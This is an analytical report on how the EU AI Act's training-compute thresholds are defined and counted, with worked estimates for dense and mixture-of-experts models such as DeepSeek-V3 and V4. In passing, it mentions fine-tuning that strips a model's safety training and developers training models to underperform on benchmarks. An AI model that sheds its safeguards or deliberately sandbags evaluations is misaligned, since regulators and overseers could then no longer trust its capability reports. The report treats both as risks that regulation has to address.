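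Their definition is easier to apply than the Commission's, because an engineer can usually tell whether a calculation fed into a parameter update. Under the Commission's definition, a provider has to decide what "contributed" to a capability, and two honest providers could decide differently. But the Commission's definition is harder to get around, because a provider cannot reduce its total by moving work from training to data preparation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge how little anyone outside the companies knows. Of the developers that had recently released models specialised in reasoning, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

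### Calculating compute from the chips

Providers may estimate the total from the model, with 6·P·D or a more detailed count of operations, or from the hardware. The European Commission gives this formula for the second method:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's top speed in operations per second and U the average share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

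One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a faster successor to the A100. Multiplying by 3,600 gives N · L, about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The top speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%:

(1.33 × 10^9) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's result of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP is doubtful for another reason. By the formula 6·P·D, a model with a billion parameters would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran at far less than half their top speed, or they did a lot of work that the formula omits. With a more typical 15 trillion tokens, the same model would have taken about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the 10^23 threshold that the example is meant to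 support. A provider can measure its own utilisation and so should not make an error this large, but an outsider checking the provider's figure may well make one.

With the same chips and assumed utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish in a little over three weeks.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, so an honest estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Requiring two significant figures in the notification is slightly odd given this margin. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which at least lets the AI Office check the reasoning. Erben and colleagues suggest verifying the result by comparing the two methods of calculation, protecting whistleblowers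 and monitoring large computing clusters.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers it one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for the compute used in further training is one third of the compute that trained the original.

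The recruitment firm would fall far below the one-third threshold. If it fine-tunes a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of job applications, it uses 6 × 10^19 FLOP. If training the original model took 10^25 FLOP, the fine-tuning uses six millionths of that amount. To exceed one third, the firm would need more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

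The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data require more compute on a larger model. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, a firm that modified a large model would become a provider after training on far less data than a firm that modified a small one.

A firm often does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took. The threshold is then one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 if it does not. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a firm that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, but a firm that does not know can use only a tenth of that. Suppliers that keep their training compute secret therefore leave their customers with a stricter limit.

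A firm that passes the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The firm must then notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

A downstream company can also become a provider without training a model. A developer may clearly exclude the EU from the places where others can distribute or use its model. If a company still builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

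The main weakness of the one-third rule is that it can miss small modifications that matter a great deal. A short round of fine-tuning that taught a model to ignore its safety training could change its systemic risk considerably while using far less than a thousandth of the original compute. Because the rule is only an indication, the Commission could still treat whoever did this as a provider. Another study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. That would address the problem more directly, but the firm would have to test the model before and after the change, whereas it can estimate compute before it starts.

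## Does training compute stand for capability?

The Act's presumption depends on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it to any other test a regulator could apply before a model exists. Their critics think the proxy is already too crude and getting worse.

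### The case for a crude filter

Most of Heim and Koessler's argument is practical. A developer can calculate compute from the plan for a training run, before there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to reduce without weakening the model. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with the same architecture and training method, less compute means a worse model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the total from its own records, without seeing the training data or the model's design.

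A compute threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, assuming fairly low chip rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. Few university groups or small start-ups spend that much on one run, so most stay out of the upper tier without an exemption. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

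Checking from outside is harder for the EU than this argument implies. Erben and colleagues report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand usage records from cloud companies.

Heim and Koessler think the consequences of passing the compute threshold should depend on how good a test it is. They say passing it should lead to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results should decide which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then studies the risk in detail.

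They would not use training compute in most other AI rules. Discrimination in hiring depends partly on how a firm uses a model, and copyright or privacy problems can arise with a model of any size. On this view, a compute threshold is not a substitute for the data duties in Article 10 of the 2021 draft.

### Prediction error and real tasks

The best evidence that compute indicates capability concerns pre-training, the main training run. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that plots each model's training compute against its error in predicting the next token. Models trained with more compute clearly have lower error.

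But few people care about a model's prediction error for its own sake. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and what models can do as weak, even when performance is averaged over many tasks. The correlation is good enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks. They do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on a single task.

One example comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Models used to need about 34 billion parameters to get 80% of the answers right. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. The small models still seemed to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across different subjects.

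Abilities can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. They may well be right, but all-or-nothing scoring matches what a regulator usually cares about, which is whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

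This evidence supports using compute to sort models roughly by general ability. It is much weaker evidence that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has a particular ability, such as breaking into computers. The Act relies on both inferences, because it selects models by their general capability but then imposes duties to address particular risks.

### The case against

The best-known case against thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted". In 2024 Hooker headed the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how the law treats them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the argument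 for policymakers and disputes two of the correlations separately.

The first objection to using training compute as a measure of capability is that cleaner data, fine-tuning and new architectures can all improve a model without a matching rise in compute. Cohere points to Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion.

This comparison is weaker evidence against using compute to measure capability than it looks, because it counts parameters. The developers reported about 3.5 trillion training tokens for Falcon and 15 trillion for Llama 3, so by the formula 6·P·D, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 took 7 × 10^23. Falcon is more than 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. Llama 3 also came out later, when its developers had better methods. The example shows that a model can outperform one trained with five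 times as much compute, but not that this happens often among models of the same age.

Cohere's second objection is to inferring risk from capability, and it is harder to answer. Cohere compares measuring a model's compute to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises patients' notes. Toxic or biased training data can also make a small model harmful. Cohere adds that multilingual models tend to need more compute for each language they cover. A compute threshold could therefore place a greater burden on developers who try to serve all 24 of the EU's official languages.

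Heim and Koessler would reply that other parts of the Act deal with use, and that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. Erben and colleagues answer the first criticism by pointing to the Commission's power to designate models that fall below the threshold. The strength of that answer depends on how well the Commission can find efficient models that nobody has notified it about.

Another objection is that the threshold favours one way of building AI. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argue that the Act reduces a question about a model's qualities to a single technical measure. In their view, companies and officials then put their effort into working out whether a model passes the threshold instead of whether it is dangerous, and some companies will try to manipulate the count. Amazon and Microsoft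 were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the views in the paper are the authors' own. They seem right about the effort, since much of the 2025 Guidelines deals with what to count.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, are more sympathetic to thresholds but worry that capability can increase without a matching rise in the counted compute. They describe four ways this can happen: fine-tuning, reusing what an existing model has learned (as in distillation), enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, and using more compute when the model runs. They want lawmakers to adjust the count for each. The EU's count already includes a provider's own fine-tuning, but not the compute used to train the parent model in distillation or the compute used when the model runs.

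### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

The 231 models that support the case for compute also show why a fixed compute figure becomes a poorer measure of capability over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, from the same number of language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a similar range, a two- to sixfold improvement in efficiency each year.

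Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, its author took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute needed fell. A weighted average of these lines, using weights the author chose subjectively, gave 60 times a year. The median was 16 times a year.

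| Basis of the estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (range 1.8 to 6.3) | 28 months (range 15 to 48) |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, objected that the highest figure depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next developer could match them with much less compute. The objection is convincing if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a regulator may also want to know how soon smaller companies can match a leading model, even one trained inefficiently, and the high figure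 is relevant to that.

GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even at the slower rate, with the compute required halving every 8.4 months, a developer could have matched its performance about nine months later with less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support for compute thresholds. Most of the individual innovations it tested gave small gains, which together came to less than a factor of ten and about a tenth of all improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Larger gains came from innovations that work better at larger scale, so developers had to keep spending more on compute to benefit from them. If this is correct, the averages greatly overstate how much a developer with a small budget gains from better methods.

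The yearly gain in capability that developers get from the same amount of training compute is similarly uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability scale and compares models trained with similar amounts of compute. The yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on this scale, with a median of about 0.4.

In principle, a regulator could account for better methods by using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as an older standard would count as 2 × 10^25. But estimates of the yearly gain differ so much that two honest companies could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than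 actual compute, but much harder to measure.

How much better training methods weaken the compute threshold depends on what the upper tier is for. If the aim is to cover the leading models, better methods are less of a problem, because the largest developers benefit from them too. Erben and colleagues note that these developers have tended to use the savings to train larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Compute could therefore still identify the leading models even as each operation achieves more. But if lawmakers mainly fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a weapon, the models that a fixed threshold exempts will become more capable every year. The choice between these aims also affects where the threshold should be set.

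### Reasoning, distillation and compute at the time of use

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually if it weakened at all. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%.

OpenAI released o1 soon afterwards, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models undergo a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later stages used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. They admit they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier, and warn that a single model may not be representative.

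Reasoning training's share of total compute is less of a problem for the threshold than the amount of capability it adds per operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on difficult science and mathematics questions. A small amount of reasoning training produced a large improvement, while the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The Act counts both kinds of operation equally. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed, would now be worse because it would leave out the operations that improve reasoning most.

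Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Meyers and colleagues argue that the small model probably inherits the risks of the large one. They may be overstating this, since the small model often loses some of the large one's abilities, but nobody can tell from the small model's training compute how many it has kept.

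The threshold does not count compute spent when a model is used. With more of this compute, a model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it in this way. It also says that the benefit often levels off, so someone who gave 100,000 times the usual compute to a model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of it. Ansari (2026) says in *Beyond Training* that these changes have made the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

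Erben and colleagues consider compute at the time of use outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because customers add it later. That is only partly true now that developers sell models that reason by default and can decide how long those models reason. A better reason to leave it out is that the threshold would otherwise depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could move in and out of the upper tier from one question to the next. The Commission would do better to allow generous compute at the time of use when it tests a model's capabilities.

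### Benchmarks and reach as alternatives

The Commission could measure capability directly. Cohere proposes covering models that score in the top percentiles on a set of regularly updated benchmarks, so the threshold would rise as models improve. This fits the Act's definition well, because it compares each model with the best ones available. It would also cover a capable model trained with little compute.

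Benchmarks have weaknesses of their own. Erben and colleagues note that results change with the wording of a prompt, and that a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly. A low score may also mean only that the testers did not know how to get the best out of the model. Above all, nobody can run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet. Combining many tests reduces some of these problems but can hide important differences. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on its combined capabilities index, at 166, but did not lead in software engineering.

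Some companies would accept compute for the time being. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft 2025 Guidelines, calls capability evaluations the best measure but prefers compute to the amount of training data or investment. It proposes letting providers choose a capability test instead of compute. An optional test would probably help companies more than the Commission, since providers would choose whichever method kept their models out of the upper tier.

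*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available". It adds that a mistake does little harm if the only consequence is that a company has to register a model. The Act requires considerably more than registration, so this argument supports the duty to notify better than the duties in Article 55.

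Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. It does not depend on how a model works, and it reflects how many people a failure could affect. They consider it much harder to game and easier to measure, despite the problems with open and unreleased models that came up in 2023. Heim and Koessler would use it alongside compute, to catch the most widely used models as well as the most capable. Combining the two seems the better approach, and counting users could help with the widespread bias that concerns Hacker and colleagues.

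Erben and colleagues also suggest using benchmarks to check the compute that developers report. A model that scored unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. This could expose under-reporting, but it would also cast suspicion on developers who had simply found a better method. The weaker the link between compute and capability becomes, the more false alarms the check will produce.

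### ESM3 and the limits of designation

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins and predict their structure and function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon. Researchers disagree about how much such tools would help an attacker, but the paper's legal argument is useful whichever side is right. The paper's own assessment of ESM3 is a qualitative judgement based on the model's documentation.

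The ESM3 paper gives a training compute of about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. Its guidelines expect general-purpose models to generate language or to make images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give a model trained specifically on physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

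The Act itself is less clear, because its criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that lawmakers expected some biology models to qualify. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 is general within its field because it performs many protein tasks with little retraining. They suggest that the Commission adopt this reading and designate the model, preferably while revising the guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as posing systemic risk, though this would take much longer.

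The paper attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone. But with the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, the formula 6·P·D gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper's figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, far better. If it belongs to that version, the open model that most concerns Qureshi and colleagues falls below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's test for general-purpose models.

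Lowering the systemic-risk threshold would not bring in dangerous models that are too specialised for this part of the Act. Even at 10^23 FLOP, the threshold would apply only to models that the Commission already regarded as general-purpose. Designation can make up for a bad estimate of capability, as Erben and colleagues say, but it does not help with these specialised models.

### Filter or verdict

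Hardly anyone in this debate wants compute to be the final test. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Ansari accepts it as a first screen. Cohere concedes that thresholds have some merit but wants other measures alongside them. Meyers and colleagues say the threshold let the law start without long arguments about vaguer criteria, and they expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience.

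The Act treats compute as somewhat more than a filter, because a provider whose model passes the threshold takes on all the duties in Article 55 at once. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act largely consistent with their advice, since the safeguards a provider needs depend on the risks it finds. That is fair for safeguards, but once the model is classified, the provider must pay for evaluations, security and incident reporting whatever the evaluations show.

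Compute would fail even as a filter if models well below the threshold regularly ranked among the most capable of their time on a wide range of tasks. One or two exceptions a year would not be enough to show this failure, because the Commission could designate them. The practical case for the threshold would also be much weaker if evaluators learned to forecast dangerous capabilities reliably before training.

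The critics' case would be weaker if the leading models continued to be above the threshold for several years and models below it stayed behind even with far more compute at the time of use. A fair test would compare models released at about the same time, so that improvements in methods did not distort the result. Leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can hardly run this test, but the Commission can because it has the power to demand the figures.

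## How to count compute for sparse models

Compute figures are comparable only if developers count in the same way, which is difficult for sparse models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Its training compute under the formula 6·P·D is about a third of the 10^25 threshold if P counts only the parameters used on each token, and six times the threshold if P counts all of them. The Commission has published no formula for such models, so the choice of P has to be based on its general rule and on how the models work.

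### How a mixture of experts works

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which compares tokens with one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts. Despite their name, the experts are pieces of one network. Developers usually train them together from the start and do not assign them subjects.

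According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), a typical layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 257 experts with about 44 million parameters each. One of them is shared and processes every token. A small component called the router chooses among the other 256. DeepSeek's own account, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), describes what happens to each token:

1. The router compares the numbers that represent the token with a list of numbers for each expert, and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
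2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token. The other 248 do nothing.
4. The layer weights the eight outputs by their scores, adds them to the shared expert's output and the original input, and passes the sum to the next layer.

In the backward pass, the error flows back only through the parts that produced the output, so the training program calculates corrections for nine experts, the attention part and the router. Together these have about 585 million parameters, roughly 5% of the 11.5 billion in the layer. Adding up the active parameters in all the layers gives the total of 37 billion.

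If the router sent most tokens to a few experts, the others would learn little and the chips holding them would sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a small bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. With the load spread evenly, each of the 256 experts processes about one token in 32, or some 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens.

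All 671 billion parameters were therefore trained, but most of them on a small part of the data. Using the total as P in 6·P·D would assume that every expert processed every token.

### The gap in the Guidelines

The European Commission offers 6·P·D only for "some dense" large language models, and defines P as the total number of parameters. This works for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For other neural networks, a more general rule multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass. An expert that does not run performs no operations, so this rule suggests counting only active parameters. But the Commission's annex does not state this explicitly, and none of its eight worked examples uses a separate formula for a sparse model.

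The April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was clearer. In it, the AI Office offered the formula for all large models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass". The final version dropped those words and restricted the formula to dense models. The policy probably did not change, since the general rule gives the same answer, but providers of sparse models lost the one sentence they could have relied on.

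Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only the experts that run. They apply the same principle to a finer kind of sparsity, in which training sets some individual parameters to zero and the chip skips them.

Their annex follows the advice on mixture of experts with a formula that is easy to misapply to such models. The formula, (2 × active + 4 × total) × D, is for models in which some parameters are frozen, meaning that training no longer changes them. "Active" here appears to mean the parameters that are still being trained. A provider that mistakenly applied the formula to DeepSeek-V3 would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model in the upper tier.

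### DeepSeek-V3 by two methods

The two readings of P give these results:

Active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Other estimates support the lower figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference. Using 250 billion would bring the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates a total of 2.9 × 10^24 with its own scaling model.

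The chip-hours provide a stronger check. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million of them for the main training run, on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links between chips but the same top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, about 1,979 trillion operations per second. Much of the training used 8-bit arithmetic. If every chip had run continuously at that speed, the cluster would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The total-parameter figure is more than three times that, so it cannot be the number of operations performed.

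### Which top speed to use

The hardware method is less precise because it depends on two values that outsiders often have to assume. One is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues say normally ranges from 20% to 60%. The other is the chip's top speed, which roughly doubles when the chip uses half as many bits for each number.

Chipmakers also advertise a hardware-sparse speed, which is twice the dense speed. It applies when a model has zeros in a fixed pattern, and it includes the multiplications that the chip skips. This kind of sparsity is unrelated to mixture of experts, which is also called sparsity.

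The table shows what the same 2.664 million chip-hours would give under different assumptions.

| Top speed per chip (operations per second) | 20% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 989 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit: 1,979 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, hardware-sparse: 3,958 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

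DeepSeek itself would not face this uncertainty, because a provider can measure how many operations its chips actually performed per second, which is all the method needs. The active count of 3.3 × 10^24 corresponds to 35% of the 16-bit top speed, 17% of the 8-bit top speed or 9% of the hardware-sparse top speed, all of which describe the same work. The error arises when someone combines a utilisation measured against one top speed with a different top speed, or assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples.

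An assumption of 50% is especially likely to be too high for sparse models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that communication between chips tends to limit how fast these models train. Tokens have to travel between experts on different chips, and each token requires little arithmetic. DeepSeek found that communication would have taken about as long as computation, and had to redesign its training software to overlap the two.

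The Commission could also be more specific about how providers should calculate the top speed of their chips. In its draft, the AI Office told providers to use a weighted average if they trained with several number formats. The final text includes an instruction to average only across different types of chip. The missing instruction would have helped with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained using 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications but higher precision for attention, the router and the output.

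The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The evidence favours this approach, even though an 8-bit operation is less exact and uses fewer computing resources. In tests on two smaller models, DeepSeek found that 8-bit training changed the prediction error by less than 0.25%. If each 8-bit operation counted as half, a developer could halve its reported compute by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training, with almost no loss of accuracy.

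Erben and colleagues agree with equal counting but depart from it in one example. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for an experimental design that replaces multiplications with additions. They derive this figure from the energy saved, not the number of operations. An addition still counts as one operation under the Commission's rule, so energy savings alone cannot justify such a large reduction.

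### DeepSeek-V4 and the edge of the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 is far enough below the threshold that a modest error would not change its classification. Its successor is a harder case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. Its router selects six of 384 experts, and one shared expert always runs. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

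6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below the threshold. Training on slightly more than a trillion additional tokens would have taken the model over it. Counting total parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, or 32 times the threshold. The ratio of total to active parameters has risen from 18 in V3 to 33 in V4-Pro, so the choice between them now has a larger effect on the estimate.

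The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro covers only the main training run and leaves out attention. For V3, DeepSeek's own figure per token was about 13% higher than the formula's, and a similar correction would put V4-Pro at 1.1 × 10^25. The correction may be smaller for V4 because its attention design is different, but anything a little over 3% would still put V4-Pro above the Act's 10^25 threshold.

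Both generations also have an extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead. Megatron Core's developers count it separately, as 14 billion parameters on top of V3's 671 billion. Although the module can be removed before release, its compute should count, because DeepSeek used it to improve the main model and training it also updates parameters that the two share. Based on the sizes of its parts, the module adds roughly 4% to V3's compute per token. A similar addition in V4-Pro would use up the remaining margin by itself.

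Later training adds to the compute total, but some of it is excluded. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent models in distillation, which here are the specialists. If DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the final model, all of that compute would have counted.

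V4-Pro has therefore probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but an outsider cannot be sure. The Commission allows a 30% error margin, which is ten times the gap between the simple estimate and the threshold, so DeepSeek could in good faith have reported a figure on either side of the threshold.

### Padding, long texts and other complications

The router adds little to the total. In V3 it has 1.8 million parameters per layer, about 0.3% of the layer's active parameters. Padding can have a larger effect, because some training programs give every expert a fixed number of places for tokens and fill the empty ones with zeros, which the chips still process. With a quarter more places than tokens, the experts would do a quarter more operations than the formula predicts. When an expert has too few places, these programs may skip the surplus tokens, which reduces the number of operations.

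DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens, so skipped tokens do not complicate its compute count. For other models, the Commission's general rule suggests leaving padding out, because multiplying zeros adds nothing to a model's capabilities. A provider that uses the hardware method would have to subtract the compute used on padding.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a more ambiguous case. When training became unstable, DeepSeek chose the experts for each batch in advance, using a slightly older version of the model. This required an extra forward pass, which added about a third more operations while the method was in use. DeepSeek used it only for short periods and calls the overall overhead negligible. The extra pass seems to belong in the count, since it determined which parameters training would update.

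If a sparse model uses a different number of experts for different tokens, the provider has to use the average number of active parameters over the whole run. The number of experts used per token is also a design choice that can change the training compute considerably. DeepSeek notes that V3 could have used up to 13 routed experts per token instead of eight without more communication. That would have raised the active parameters to about 50 billion and the training compute to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, without changing the total number of parameters.

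On long texts, the simple formula misses a larger share of the compute for sparse models than for dense ones, because attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer and a sparse model does less other computation. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on texts of about 4,000 tokens. If attention accounts for the extra 28 billion operations per token, the same design would need about 900 billion for attention at 128,000 tokens. That is four times as many as the active parameters require, so the simple formula would miss most of the compute.

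V4 compresses its attention to avoid this extra compute. Its training began with texts of 4,000 tokens and ended with texts of a million, but DeepSeek does not give the number of tokens at each length, so outsiders cannot calculate the correction for attention. V4-Pro would pass the Commission's one-twelfth rule for ignoring attention even at a million tokens, so the rule does not help here.

### Experts that began as other models

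Developers can make a sparse model from a trained dense model by copying its feed-forward parts several times to form the experts, then continuing training so that the copies diverge. The European Commission requires providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build into a model. The original training run therefore counts, but presumably only once, because copying the weights takes no further training.

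The rule has larger consequences when the experts come from different models. Suppose a developer trains eight models separately, with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, and joins them into a mixture of experts. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the combined model in the upper tier before any further training.

Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the eight, or 2 × 10^24. They argue that such a combination mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. They admit that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that anyone does so.

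The Commission's approach seems better for this purpose because it is harder to get around and fits the word "cumulative" in the Act. It can overstate the combined model's capabilities, but the provider can raise that when it contests the presumption.

If the eight models share a base that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each then received another 3 × 10^23, the developer has used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Counting each model in full would give 1.8 × 10^25, because the base would be counted eight times. Erben and colleagues state, in their advice on merging, that a shared base counts once. The Commission's text does not cover this case, but it would be hard to justify counting the same operations eight times.

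The April draft gave mixture of experts as an example of combining smaller models. This was misleading because developers train most mixture-of-experts models as a whole. The final version no longer includes the example.

### A billion parameters of which kind?

Lawmakers did not specify whether the billion parameters in Recital 98, the Act's guide to which models are general-purpose, are active or total. The total is the more natural reading, because a sparse model still has the parameters it is not using. The AI Office draft suggests counting active parameters instead, because a footnote to its compute test specified those active in each forward pass.

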